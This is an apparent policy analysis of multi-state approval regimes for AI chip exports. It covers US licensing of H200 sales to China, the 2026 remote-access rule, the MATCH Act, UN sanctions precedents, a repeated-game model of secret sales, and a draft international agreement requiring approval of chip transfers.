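TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so testing them in the United States adds a stop on the way to China. Eligible H200s that make this stop are subject to a 25% tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. If H200s cost as much as the H100s priced earlier, the tariff on 10,000 would be about $78 million.

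The first figures, reported by Mathur in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, show that companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS approved 879,868 of them, or 26%. Some of the remaining applications may still have been pending rather than refused.

Many approvals were for 75,000 chips. Nvidia was allowed to sell that many H200s to Alibaba, and Tencent was allowed to buy 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. One licence can cover several shipments, so the earlier estimate of 450 shipments a quarter probably overstates the number of cases. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the January rule to add only about 100 applications a year. If a regime reviewed orders this large, the number of cases would be less of a problem than the amount at stake in each.

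The approvals became controversial partly because the Pentagon lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese military companies. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) highlights the sales to both companies. But BIS applies its own definition of a military end user, so a company on the Pentagon's list can still pass the test for a licence. Since two departments of one government can classify the same buyer differently, a committee of several governments would need to agree on a common definition or accept frequent disputes.

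### China's own permission

None of the chips that BIS had approved by 11 May had shipped by then, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. In August, China began letting some in under case-by-case import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that US licences allowed each buyer up to 100,000 chips, but that buyers had to keep most of them outside the mainland. That limit is higher than the 75,000 in many of the US approvals, perhaps because some buyers had more than one supplier.

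By November several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, but Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports. Earlier in the year Chinese officials had reportedly told companies that they could buy limited numbers for training models. The officials wanted them to run the trained models on Chinese processors.

China's condition is hard to meet under the American rules. If Alibaba must keep most of its H200s outside the mainland, it might want to put them in a data centre in Malaysia, but BIS still presumes denial for Chinese companies' facilities abroad. BIS also presumes denial for re-exports, so Alibaba couldn't easily store the chips in a third country and move them to the mainland later.

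Hong Kong fits both sets of rules better than most places because it is outside the mainland but US export law counts it as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). This may be one reason so many chips were waiting there.

However, the figure of 600,000 is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At the earlier H100 price, the stockpile would be worth nearly $19 billion. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales to China in the quarter to 25 October for its licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200. At the same price, that would be about 77,000 chips. Nvidia may have sold some of the stock in an earlier quarter or not yet recorded the sales, or the two unnamed sources may have been wrong about the number.

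The seller can also stop a transaction. On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre chips to China. Financial Express reported that the company did not publicly explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. By then the American licences had been of little use to many of the buyers. A joint committee might have learned in the spring, before Nvidia set aside hundreds of thousands of chips, that China intended to admit only a fraction of them, but the committee would not have removed China's reason for refusing the rest.

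### Chinese companies outside China

US controls depend on where a company is headquartered as well as where the chips are going. A Chinese firm that buys H200s for a subsidiary in Europe needs a licence, just as it would for a data centre in Shanghai. BIS introduced this requirement in November 2023, but its status later became unclear.

In January 2025, the Biden administration moved the requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up worldwide licensing for AI chips. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the new rule. Some exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied. On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that it did. Until further notice, legitimate data-centre operators could keep using chips they already had.

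Chinese companies could still rent chips abroad, including Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the January rule did not make available to China. BIS addressed this with an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. This group also includes Iran, Iraq, Haiti and the Central African Republic, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

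Twelve million TPP equals about 758 H100s or H200s. That many chips could complete a training run the size of DeepSeek-R1's in about four months, at the efficiency assumed earlier. A Chinese developer can therefore rent, without a licence, enough computing power for serious work, but would find it hard to train the largest models.

Data centres that share workloads count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's chips across several linked buildings. This rule is well suited to limiting the training of large models, which depends on fast connections between chips. A company that only wants to run trained models has less need for linked sites and could rent smaller amounts from several unconnected operators.

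The rule also covers chips that have already arrived. If an operator abroad starts renting more than the permitted amount to Chinese companies, it needs permission for the change of use, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*. Exporters must check how a data centre screens its customers. If the operator won't provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knew about any prohibited use.

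Operators that already had Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, or they "face future export restrictions". BIS can take 90 days to resolve an application or refer it to the President, so an operator that applied a week after the rule took effect could miss the deadline. Morrison Foerster also think some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier rental arrangements could be challenged.

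The same rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Before this, shipments to about 40 countries needed licences, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). Shipments to American-owned recipients in these five countries are exempt if the exporter or other supplier reports the transactions. A separate licence requirement covers shipments to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for deals that involve only approved companies. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

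For 10,000 H200s, the result in early December 2026 depends heavily on who owns the data centre and who uses it:

| Buyer and use | US treatment |
|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Licence needed, case-by-case review if it meets the January conditions |
| Chinese company in Malaysia | Licence needed, presumption of denial |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia, local customers | Licence needed since 19 November |
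| American company in Malaysia, no restricted customers | No licence, but monthly reports |
| German company in Germany, European customers | No licence |
| German company in Germany, 1,000 chips rented to a Chinese company | Licence needed, case-by-case review |

BIS is more open to approving H200 sales to a Chinese company in Shanghai than to the same company's data centre in Malaysia, even though American officials might find it easier to inspect the chips in Malaysia. One explanation is that the January rule was a political concession for sales from the United States to China, and BIS kept the older presumption everywhere else.

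The November rule still applies only when chips are exported, re-exported or transferred abroad, so it does not cover a data centre in the United States that rents a Chinese customer remote access to its chips. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives has passed, would let Commerce require a licence for such access when it could seriously threaten national security or foreign policy.

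### Would Congress get to object?

Congress normally learns about chip licences after BIS has granted them. On 19 November, Brian Mast, the chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the 2018 export control law to release the details of the 879,868 approved chips. The count covered approvals only up to 11 May, so it was six months old when he released it. Even so, the committee called the release the most detailed disclosure in the law's history.

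The AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced in the House, would require Commerce to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports to China. Congress could block a licence by enacting a joint resolution within that time. Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that the House Foreign Affairs Committee backed the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January.

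This resembles a non-objection procedure, but objecting would be far harder than in the earlier examples. One diplomat on a UN sanctions committee can stop a sale with a letter. Here, both chambers of Congress would have to pass a resolution within 30 days, and the President would have to sign it or two-thirds of each chamber would have to override his refusal. A president whose own department wants to approve a sale has little reason to sign, so Congress would rarely be able to block one. The advance notice might matter more, because members could question officials and embarrass the exporter before the chips left.

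The bill has changed since January. Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that an updated version would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. A few days later, Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* described a ban of at least 18 months on chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell. It is unclear how long the final ban would last or whether the 30-day notice is still in the text. A ban would make review unnecessary because Congress would have no licences to object to.

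Leaders of both parties want to pass the measure in the annual defence bill, together with the Chip Security Act, which covers chip tracking, and the MATCH Act, which covers equipment sales by allied countries. By 4 December every lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include all three. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three measures had a good chance of becoming law, but they had not yet done so.

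The White House contributed provisions on overseas data centres to the AI OVERWATCH Act but had not endorsed it by early November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Opponents have focused on the cost to American companies. In the column *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, former congressman Tiahrt (2026) argues that Congress should leave the measures out of the NDAA to avoid harming the AI chip industry. The commercial case is weaker for H200 sales at least, because China had been turning away most of the chips before Nvidia stopped shipping them.

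### Suppliers with no seat

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all supply something needed to make an H200, but none of them reviews the American licence application. Each controls exports under its own law, mostly at an earlier stage of production.

The Netherlands and Japan license exports of chipmaking machines, so they have little control over a particular shipment of H200s. Their decisions can still cost their own companies revenue. The Dutch company ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Eastland.

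A South Korean refusal to supply Nvidia with memory would affect production sooner, within months, but it would hurt American customers as much as Chinese ones. South Korean firms must also follow American rules when they sell high-bandwidth memory elsewhere, because the US control list has a separate entry for it.

Taiwan is the only one of the four where shipments of the finished chips normally begin. It has its own export permits and its own list of restricted buyers. In 2025 it added Huawei and SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, to that list. In principle it could stop the H200s before they reached the American testing laboratory, and BIS would have no procedure for appealing the decision.

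The United States, by contrast, restricts what Taiwanese factories may deliver. Under the November rule, a factory needs a US licence to deliver certain advanced chips if BIS has neither approved the company that designed them nor recognised it as authorised. Designers from Taiwan and a group of mostly allied countries can qualify as authorised. According to Holland & Knight, Israeli designers cannot, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption because a Taiwanese factory may need a US licence to release their chips.

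Countries that receive chips are adding their own requirements. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. This is closer to the notice-only rule than to a licence. It would give Malaysia information that BIS also wants when it investigates diversion, though neither government has to share its records with the other.

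Any of several governments can thus block a sale without knowing what the others have decided. If Taiwan refused an export permit, BIS would still have an approved licence on file and Beijing might still be considering the import. If Beijing refused, the American licence would remain valid even though the chips could not be imported. Exporters have to pass information between the governments, and they have little reason to volunteer anything that might lead to a refusal.

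## How do unilateral actions weaken a shared approval regime?

If the five states in the imagined shipment agreed to review one another's chip sales, each would still run its own customs service and licensing office, so any of them could act without the others. A state might let through goods the group would have stopped, or stop goods the group would have allowed. Either action can give the other members less reason to follow the procedure.

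### Five ways to act alone

- Selling without notice: the exporter's government lets the 10,000 H100s leave and tells nobody.
- Undercutting: one member has refused to sell to the data-centre operator, and another approves the sale.
- Reinterpreting a rule: a member claims that the rule doesn't cover what it is doing, for example because renting out chips isn't a transfer.
- Blocking the monitor: a member prevents the body that checks compliance from meeting, publishing its findings or continuing to exist.
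- Imposing controls on allies: a member uses its own law to prohibit sales by companies in other member states, whose governments haven't agreed.

Other members can't respond to a secret sale until they discover it. Undercutting is usually done openly, and a regime may even permit it, as CoCom did through its national interest exceptions. A state that reinterprets a rule claims to be obeying it, so the others have to win an argument about the text before they can accuse it of cheating. Blocking a monitor often breaks no rule, because the procedure gives members a veto.

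Imposing controls on allies makes trade stricter but weakens a shared regime, because allies lose their say over their own exports. That say is the main benefit of membership for them.

### When does restraint pay?

A simple repeated game shows why secret sales are so damaging. Two states supply AI chips, and each decides every quarter whether to sell to a buyer they both consider dangerous. Their payoffs combine revenue and security in arbitrary units. If both refrain, each earns 3. If only one sells, it earns 4 and the other earns 0, because the other has given up the revenue and still faces a better-equipped buyer. If both sell, each earns 1.

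| | Other state refrains | Other state sells |
|---|---|---|
| This state refrains | 3 | 0 |
| This state sells | 4 | 1 |

In a single quarter, a state earns more by selling, whatever the other state does. Both therefore sell and earn 1, although each would earn 3 if both refrained. If they face this choice every quarter, they can do better by agreeing to refrain until either discovers a sale by the other, and to sell in every quarter after that.

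Whether this threat works depends on how much each state values the future. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of one unit of payoff next quarter. A state that always refrains earns 3 a quarter, worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. If it sells secretly and the other state finds out after d quarters, it earns 4 for d quarters and 1 in every quarter after that:

value of cheating = [4(1 − δᵈ) + δᵈ] / (1 − δ)

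Restraint is worth at least as much when 3 ≥ 4 − 3δᵈ, which simplifies to:

δᵈ ≥ 1/3

With a discount factor of 0.9, restraint is worth 30. The value of cheating depends on how long the sales stay secret:

| Quarters before discovery | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.0 | Refrain |
| 4 | 20.3 | Refrain |
| 10 | 29.5 | Refrain |
| 11 | 30.6 | Cheat |

Restraint thus survives a delay of 10 quarters but not 11. If a government cares less about the future, perhaps because it expects to lose an election, restraint survives only shorter delays. With a discount factor of 0.8, the limit is four quarters. Large orders also lower the limit. If selling alone earned 5 instead of 4, the limit at a discount factor of 0.9 would fall from 10 quarters to six. The several years between Toshiba Machine's sales to the Soviet Union and the public scandal could easily exceed any of these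 limits.

Advance notification lets the other state respond to a reported sale before the chips leave. If that state can also object, the seller has no chance to profit before the response. A government planning a secret sale won't file a notice, but the duty to notify still makes a violation easier to prove. The other state only has to find the chips and show that it received no notice. Without that duty, it would also have to show that the seller had promised not to make that sale. Notices also keep legitimate sales from looking like secret ones, which matters when mistaking one for the other could end the agreement.

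The model omits much of what makes real regimes difficult. It assumes that states eventually discover every secret sale and never accuse anyone wrongly, so it relies on a permanent punishment that would be reckless in practice. It includes no third supplier that could sell whatever the other two withhold. It also assumes the harm ends when the sales end, but chips and chipmaking machines keep working for years.

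The model assumes that a state that discovers a sale will punish the seller by starting to sell too, which may be its most questionable assumption for AI chips. If the Netherlands sold restricted machines to China, the United States might still prefer to withhold its own. The Dutch would then have no reason to fear an American sale, and Washington would need some other penalty to dissuade them.

### Oil for North Korea

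The UN committee for North Korea had more trouble punishing violations than detecting them. In December 2017 the Security Council limited the country's imports of refined oil products, such as diesel and kerosene, to 500,000 barrels a year. Suppliers had to tell the committee every 30 days how much they had delivered. Once deliveries reached 95% of the cap, the committee's secretariat was to notify all states, which then had to stop deliveries for the rest of the year. Talmon and Dickmann-Peña (2020) note in *Germany accuses Russia and China of obstructing the implementation of Security Council* that only Russia and China reported any deliveries.

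Trade could therefore continue until the committee's secretariat announced that deliveries were near the limit. In three successive years, other governments asked the committee to halt deliveries. In July 2018 the United States complained of 89 illegal ship-to-ship oil transfers by 30 May. Russia put a hold on the American request and said it was seeking more information, according to the South China Morning Post. NDTV's *Russia, China Delay US Bid To Cut Off Oil To North Korea* (2018) reports that China joined the hold, which was to last six months.

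The United States and 25 other countries tried again in 2019, but Russia and China objected before the deadline, The Diplomat (2019) reported. In July 2020, 43 states gave the committee details of 56 illegal shipments in the first five months of that year, with satellite images of 20. They estimated that these shipments and the reported deliveries totaled between 600,000 and 1.6 million barrels. Russia and China replied three days later that there were too few images to conclude that North Korea had exceeded the cap.

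Russia and China also reported their deliveries in tons, while the cap was in barrels. The Council had set a conversion rate for crude oil but not for refined products, which range from about 6.4 barrels a ton for residual fuel oil to 8.4 for gasoline. The committee had to choose a rate by consensus and failed to agree for almost three years, although Russian and Chinese energy companies already used standard industry rates. China's UN mission said the question involved "complicated technical issues". Germany's ambassador, who chaired the committee, accused both countries of stalling.

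Talmon and Dickmann-Peña conclude that Russia and China used the dispute to prevent an order to stop deliveries. That seems likely, but judging by their figures, a conversion rate alone would probably not have produced the order. The two countries reported about 56,200 tons in 2019, the most in any period the article covers. Even at 8.4 barrels a ton, that is about 472,000 barrels, just below the 475,000 that would have triggered the order. To reach that threshold, the committee would also have had to count smuggled oil, which Russia or China could presumably have refused to do under the consensus rule.

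The missing rate was still useful to them. Russia argued that without the secretariat's notice, exports of refined oil fully complied with the sanctions. States were required to seize a ship in their ports or waters only if it was making prohibited deliveries, so the lack of a notice also weakened the case for stopping smugglers.

In the supplier game, punishment begins as soon as a state discovers a sale. In this case, other governments complained within months of the deliveries, but the response needed the consent of the countries whose exports it would stop. The relevant delay was the time until the seller faced consequences, and the hold alone added two quarters to it.

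A chip regime could avoid a dispute over units by fixing the formula for measuring computing power in advance. If it capped a buyer's imports in operations per second without saying whether to count the speedup from sparsity, a seller could halve its reported total by using the lower of the H100's two performance figures. Members would also need to change the rule for stopping sales, so that sales ended automatically at the cap unless members agreed to continue them. A seller could then no longer use its veto to protect its exports. An independent office would have to keep the count, or the seller could dispute the total.

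### A monitor that needs renewing

The North Korea committee relied on a panel of eight experts, which the Council had created in 2009, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. In 2018 Russia put one of the panel's reports on hold. Russia's ambassador said he disagreed with parts of it and with how the panel had done its work. A diplomatic source quoted by Firstpost said Russia mainly objected to the finding that North Korea had exceeded its oil cap.

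The two countries then also argued over the panel's independence. The United States accused Russia of pressuring the experts to change a report that described violations by Russian actors. Security Council Report's *Chronology of Events* records that Russia denied this and accused the United States of interfering by withholding the latest version from the wider UN membership.

Russia ended the UN panel of experts on North Korea in March 2024 by vetoing the renewal of its mandate. Council members had postponed the vote from 22 to 28 March to keep negotiating, but they apparently failed to produce a revised text, according to Security Council Report's *DPRK (North Korea): Vote on Panel of Experts Mandate Renewal* (2024). The United States, France, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom called the veto an attempt to silence investigations into violations by North Korea "and by Russia itself"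 (Permanent Mission of Japan to the UN's *Joint Statement Following Russia’s Veto of the Mandate Renewal* (2024)).

The United States announced that it would find another way to investigate. Governments can pool satellite images and customs records without the UN's permission, but a group outside the UN can't order deliveries stopped, as the committee can. A country that dislikes the group's findings can also dismiss them as partisan more easily than those of a panel appointed by the Secretary-General.

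In the supplier game, losing a monitor can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose a panel discovers secret sales after four quarters, but other states would need 12 quarters to discover them without it. At a discount factor of 0.9, losing the panel raises the value of cheating from 20.3 to 31.5, which is more than the value of restraint, which stays at 30.

One veto was enough to end the panel because its mandate expired unless the Council renewed it. If the mandate had lasted until a resolution ended it, the same veto power would have helped protect the panel. A member could still have blocked the appointment of experts, as Russia and China did with the restored panel for Iran. The founders of a chip regime would therefore have to settle the monitor's mandate and its appointments while they still agreed.

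### Consensus on lists, discretion over sales

Most supplier groups don't decide on individual sales. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, formed in 1975, covers exports of nuclear equipment, materials and technology. Like the Wassenaar Arrangement, it uses consensus to agree on guidelines and a list of controlled items. Russia has vetoed additions to both groups' lists, according to SIPRI. China joined the nuclear group in the 2000s, but its application to Wassenaar stalled, largely because members worried about its proliferation record.

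Adding a technology to the Wassenaar list can take up to three years even without such a veto. CSIS's *Rethinking the Wassenaar Minus One Strategy* partly blames the delay on the need for unanimity among 42 members that hold only one plenary meeting a year. The other members can't expel Russia because the arrangement has no procedure for it, and creating one would need Russia's agreement.

Wassenaar leaves licensing to national discretion, so members can undercut each other without breaking a rule. If Japan refused to license the sale of a listed machine to a Chinese factory, the Netherlands could approve a similar sale. A member can also control goods that aren't on the list, as the United States has done extensively. A new shared standard, however, requires consensus, so any member can block it.

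### Controls without Russia

"Wassenaar minus one" is a nickname for controls that Wassenaar Arrangement members adopt without Russia. France introduced national controls on quantum computing and advanced semiconductors in February 2024. The United Kingdom, Canada, Italy, Spain and several other members followed that year with their own controls or updated lists.

In September the United States added an incentive by creating a licence exception for exports of certain technologies to countries with equivalent controls. Eleven countries (nine in Europe, plus Japan and Australia) were eligible, and the exception covered 24 technologies, though not every country qualified for each one. The approach gets around Russia's veto by offering governments easier access to American goods if they adopt matching controls, while leaving them in control of their own exports if they decline.

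Unilateral action also creates some new gaps. A company may have to follow several national rules that differ slightly. Inside the European Union, goods controlled in one country can move freely to another that doesn't control them and then leave the EU. Valdis Dombrovskis, a vice-president of the European Commission, cited this problem when he argued for a uniform EU list. Some European governments were also wary of a formal new group that would explicitly target China, because Beijing might retaliate.

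Wassenaar remained useful despite these parallel controls. SIPRI points out that members discussed controls on quantum computers, semiconductors and additive manufacturing there before adopting them nationally or through the EU. The group could thus still reach technical agreement after it had lost the ability to adopt that agreement formally. But this depends on attendance, so a member can weaken the group by staying away as well as by voting no. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to the meetings and sharply reduced its contacts with foreign governments.

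The minus-one controls also involve less coordination than a non-objection regime would. Participants have similar control lists, but they don't have to notify one another of each planned sale or wait for objections. If one of them interprets its rules less strictly than the rest, the others may find out only from trade statistics or from a company that lost the contract.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, one of the three measures attached to the defence bill, would put more pressure on allies. The version in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which dates from April, would work as follows:

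1. Within 90 days, US agencies list the "chokepoint" machines to control and the factories in China and other countries of concern that make advanced chips.
2. From the day the law takes effect, they ask allied supplier states to adopt countrywide controls on the machines and a presumption of denial for sales to the listed factories.
3. After 240 days, they either certify that every ally has done this or give Congress the names of those that haven't. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally is taking verifiable steps.
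4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to machines exported from the countries that haven't complied.
5. If an ally complies later, the agencies can lift those controls. If it then relaxes its rules, they must reimpose them within 60 days of determining that it has done so.

As introduced, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026) gave allies 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. The committee text moved the latest possible deadline from 240 days to 300. Another change came during negotiations over the defence bill. An earlier version would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but Eastland reports that the revised version would require them to get American permission.

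The bill's legal basis is broader than the foreign direct product rule for chips. The bill covers foreign products with any controlled American content, as well as products containing chips presumed to have been designed or made with American technology. A Dutch machine with a single controlled American part could therefore fall under US law.

In a non-objection procedure, an objection made before the deadline blocks the action. Under the bill, an ally that objects within the 240 days gets the same American controls as one that never replies. It can avoid them only by adopting equivalent controls itself.

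While visiting Beijing on 25 November, Dutch foreign minister Tom Berendsen said his government was focused on preventing the passage of a US bill to restrict China's access to chipmaking tools (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). The Dutch foreign ministry told Politico that extraterritorial measures were "unacceptable between partners" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *America’s China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant*). Germany has also objected.

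The Dutch have commercial reasons as well as constitutional ones. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. ASML might also be unable to obey an American restriction without breaking Chinese law, because in April 2026 China gave its authorities the power to prohibit foreign companies operating there from obeying foreign rules that it considers unjustified. Just Security argues that matching Dutch controls would solve this problem, because ASML would be following Dutch law and China would lose its basis for using that power. That may be too optimistic, since China could retaliate against the Netherlands in other ways.

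### When Washington relaxes its own rules

The United States has a harder time demanding restraint from allies while it approves sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch lawmaker, complained that Washington wanted to block European machines while letting some American companies sell chips.

A government could reasonably treat the two exports differently, because a chip adds a fixed amount of computing power, while a lithography machine can help make new chips for years. A government that wants China to remain dependent on foreign suppliers might therefore let it buy some chips but no machines. But this policy also restricts a Dutch company's exports more than Nvidia's, so Dutch officials have grounds to ask whether the motive for it was security or commerce.

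Policy reversals cause problems for partners even when each decision is defensible. For example, the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule, and Congress then pushed for tighter controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that such changes make it hard for supply-chain partners like the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. Park similarly argues that disagreements within the Trump administration over the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed for China, cast doubt on the United States' commitment to its own restrictions.

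The game suggests that an ally has more reason to sell now if it thinks Washington will soon trade its controls away for a concession from Beijing. A state refrains from selling because it expects the other to refrain in later quarters, so this belief shrinks the future reward for restraint. SIPRI reports that the Trump administration has used export controls as bargaining chips in trade talks with China, so an ally could reasonably suspect that such a trade is coming.

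The defence bill might address part of the complaint, because its ban on selling Blackwell chips to China would restrict an American company, adding to the MATCH Act's restrictions on Dutch and Japanese ones. But unless the final text also covers the H200, the Dutch could still point to sales of that chip as business the United States has not given up.

### Does a leader have to act first?

Supporters of the MATCH Act argue that waiting for agreement gives China time to buy what it needs. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, before its allies had agreed to do the same. In early 2023, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to align some of their rules with the US controls. This sequence suggests that one country can get others to follow by acting first, whereas Russia could have blocked the same controls in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

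The Dutch delay in restricting some older machines also supports acting faster. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, Chinese factories now have at least 340 deep-ultraviolet lithography machines, more than double the number at the end of 2023. These machines are a generation older than ASML's best, but China's largest chipmaker uses some of them to make Huawei's AI processors.

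House Foreign Affairs Committee chairman Brian Mast said that without such tools China couldn't make its own chips and probably wouldn't be able to for years (House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026)). That claim goes too far, because China already makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which are common in cars and consumer electronics. His argument is stronger for advanced AI chips. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the chips on each wafer made with China's older machines are usable, compared with the usual 80%, so a Chinese factory has to process about twice as many wafers to get the same number of working chips.

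Supporters also deny that the bill replaces diplomacy. According to Manufacturing Dive, Senator Andy Kim, one of its sponsors, said that it reinforces diplomacy with allies. Just Security proposes pairing the bill with the STRIDE Act, which directs the State Department to agree on shared objectives with allies. It also proposes trade benefits for governments that cooperate. Under one trade agreement, Taiwan gets better access to the American market and must write the foreign direct product rule into its own regulations.

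The article also cites the Battle Act as a precedent, but that law threatened to withdraw aid that had been worth far more to Western Europe than its trade with the East. The MATCH Act offers the Netherlands no comparable benefit and instead threatens a company's sales. The precedent therefore supports a generous offer at least as well as it supports a threat.

Opponents think that coercion will damage the cooperation it is supposed to produce. CEPA, an American think tank that specialises in European security, published an argument that European governments worry more about Russia than China and no longer trust Washington to help them. It contrasts the 150 days in the original MATCH Act bill with the almost three years that Wassenaar took to negotiate. The comparison is a little unfair, because Wassenaar was a new arrangement for many countries, while the MATCH Act is meant to get a few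 suppliers to change specific rules. But the Dutch took more than 240 days to extend controls to some older machines even after they agreed to cooperate, so the shorter deadline may mostly produce American controls.

Their other concern is that China will replace foreign tools with its own. Roger Dassen, ASML's chief financial officer, said in October that more restrictions would make China develop competing technology faster. ASML has an obvious interest in that argument, but some figures fit it. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. The toolmakers also use revenue from China to fund research that keeps them ahead of Chinese rivals.

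The same figures could support the other side. China wanted its own suppliers before the 2022 controls, so those suppliers' share might have grown without the controls. An analyst at Bernstein says China's chipmakers can't shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have. If he is right, Chinese companies have replaced many ordinary foreign tools but not the ones that matter most for advanced AI chips.

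Comparing restricted tools with similar unrestricted ones would help separate these explanations. If Chinese suppliers gained market share faster in the restricted tools, the controls probably encouraged substitution. Equal growth in both would point to China's industrial policy. Researchers would also have to measure quality, because a Chinese machine that sells well but produces few usable chips hasn't replaced ASML's.

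The effect on trust is harder to measure. Governments could compare how often allies approve sales that another ally has refused, before and after Washington threatens to impose controls. They could also check whether the threatened allies keep sharing information about buyers and adopting controls on unrelated technologies, such as quantum computers. Less cooperation in these areas would support the opponents' argument, even if sales of lithography machines to China also fell.

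If the MATCH Act becomes law, it will be a better test than the 2023 agreement, because the April text sets a public deadline and expires after five years. Supporters would expect the Netherlands and Japan to adopt matching controls before the deadline and keep them after the American threat ends. Opponents would expect them to do the minimum, or to wait for American controls and relax their own policies once the law expires. The test would be slow, and China might have better tools of its own before it ends.

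## What multi-state approval systems have been proposed for AI chips?

Several researchers have proposed systems in which states would decide together who can have AI chips. The most complete proposal is a 15-article draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies the dangers of highly capable AI. It would require an international body to approve chip transfers, and the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions. By contrast, the MATCH Act would require allies to copy American controls without giving them a vote on chip sales.

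The draft is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task) until researchers know how to do so safely. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, a quarter of the number used to train DeepSeek-R1. Governments that only wanted to keep chips away from hostile armies wouldn't need such a low limit, but they could adopt the draft's procedure for transfers.

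### Fourteen days' notice

Two bodies would run the agreement. The Executive Council, whose only initial members would be the United States and China, would set policy. The Coalition Technical Body would track the chips, under a director-general whom the Council would appoint for four years and could recall.

A transfer between two member states would work as follows:

1. At least 14 days before the chips move, the states notify the technical body.
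2. The sending and receiving states agree with it on the route, on who has custody and on how the buyer will confirm receipt.
3. The technical body decides. It starts from a presumption of approval, but the chips cannot move until it has approved the transfer.
4. Inspectors may watch the move.
5. The receiving state enters the chips in its register, which it must update at least every 90 days.

Scher and colleagues' draft sets no deadline for deciding on a transfer. An exporter that has heard nothing by day 15 must keep waiting, so this is an explicit approval rule despite the presumption. The draft does set tight deadlines elsewhere. A state that another member accuses of a violation has five days to explain itself, and a state must open a suspect site to inspectors within 24 hours of the Council's request.

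Under an emergency exception, a state that moves chips for safety or security reasons can report the move as soon as practicable, and the technical body then checks that it happened as reported. The draft doesn't define an emergency, so a state that expects a refusal might claim one.

The rules differ for other goods and for buyers outside the agreement:

| Transfer | Starting point | Who must agree |
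|---|---|---|
| AI chips between members | Presumption of approval | Technical body |
| Chipmaking equipment between members | No presumption of approval | Executive Council, by consensus |
| AI chips or equipment to outsiders | Presumption of denial | Technical body |
| Other advanced chips between members | No restriction | Nobody |
| Other advanced chips to outsiders | None stated | Technical body |

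According to the notes on this article, chipmaking equipment gets stricter treatment because it stays useful for longer than chips do, so a country might join, build up its own chip industry and then leave. The Council would therefore have to consider the risk of withdrawal as well as diversion before it let a member buy a lithography machine. The Netherlands would have no vote on these sales unless it joined the Council, even when the machine came from ASML.

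### Why the limit is 16 chips

The draft's strictest rules apply to a "covered chip cluster", a set of chips with more computing speed or memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, are connected by fast links or work on the same task over a network. A covered cluster may operate only in a facility that the state has declared and inspectors can visit. The hypothetical shipment of 10,000 H100s is 625 times the threshold.

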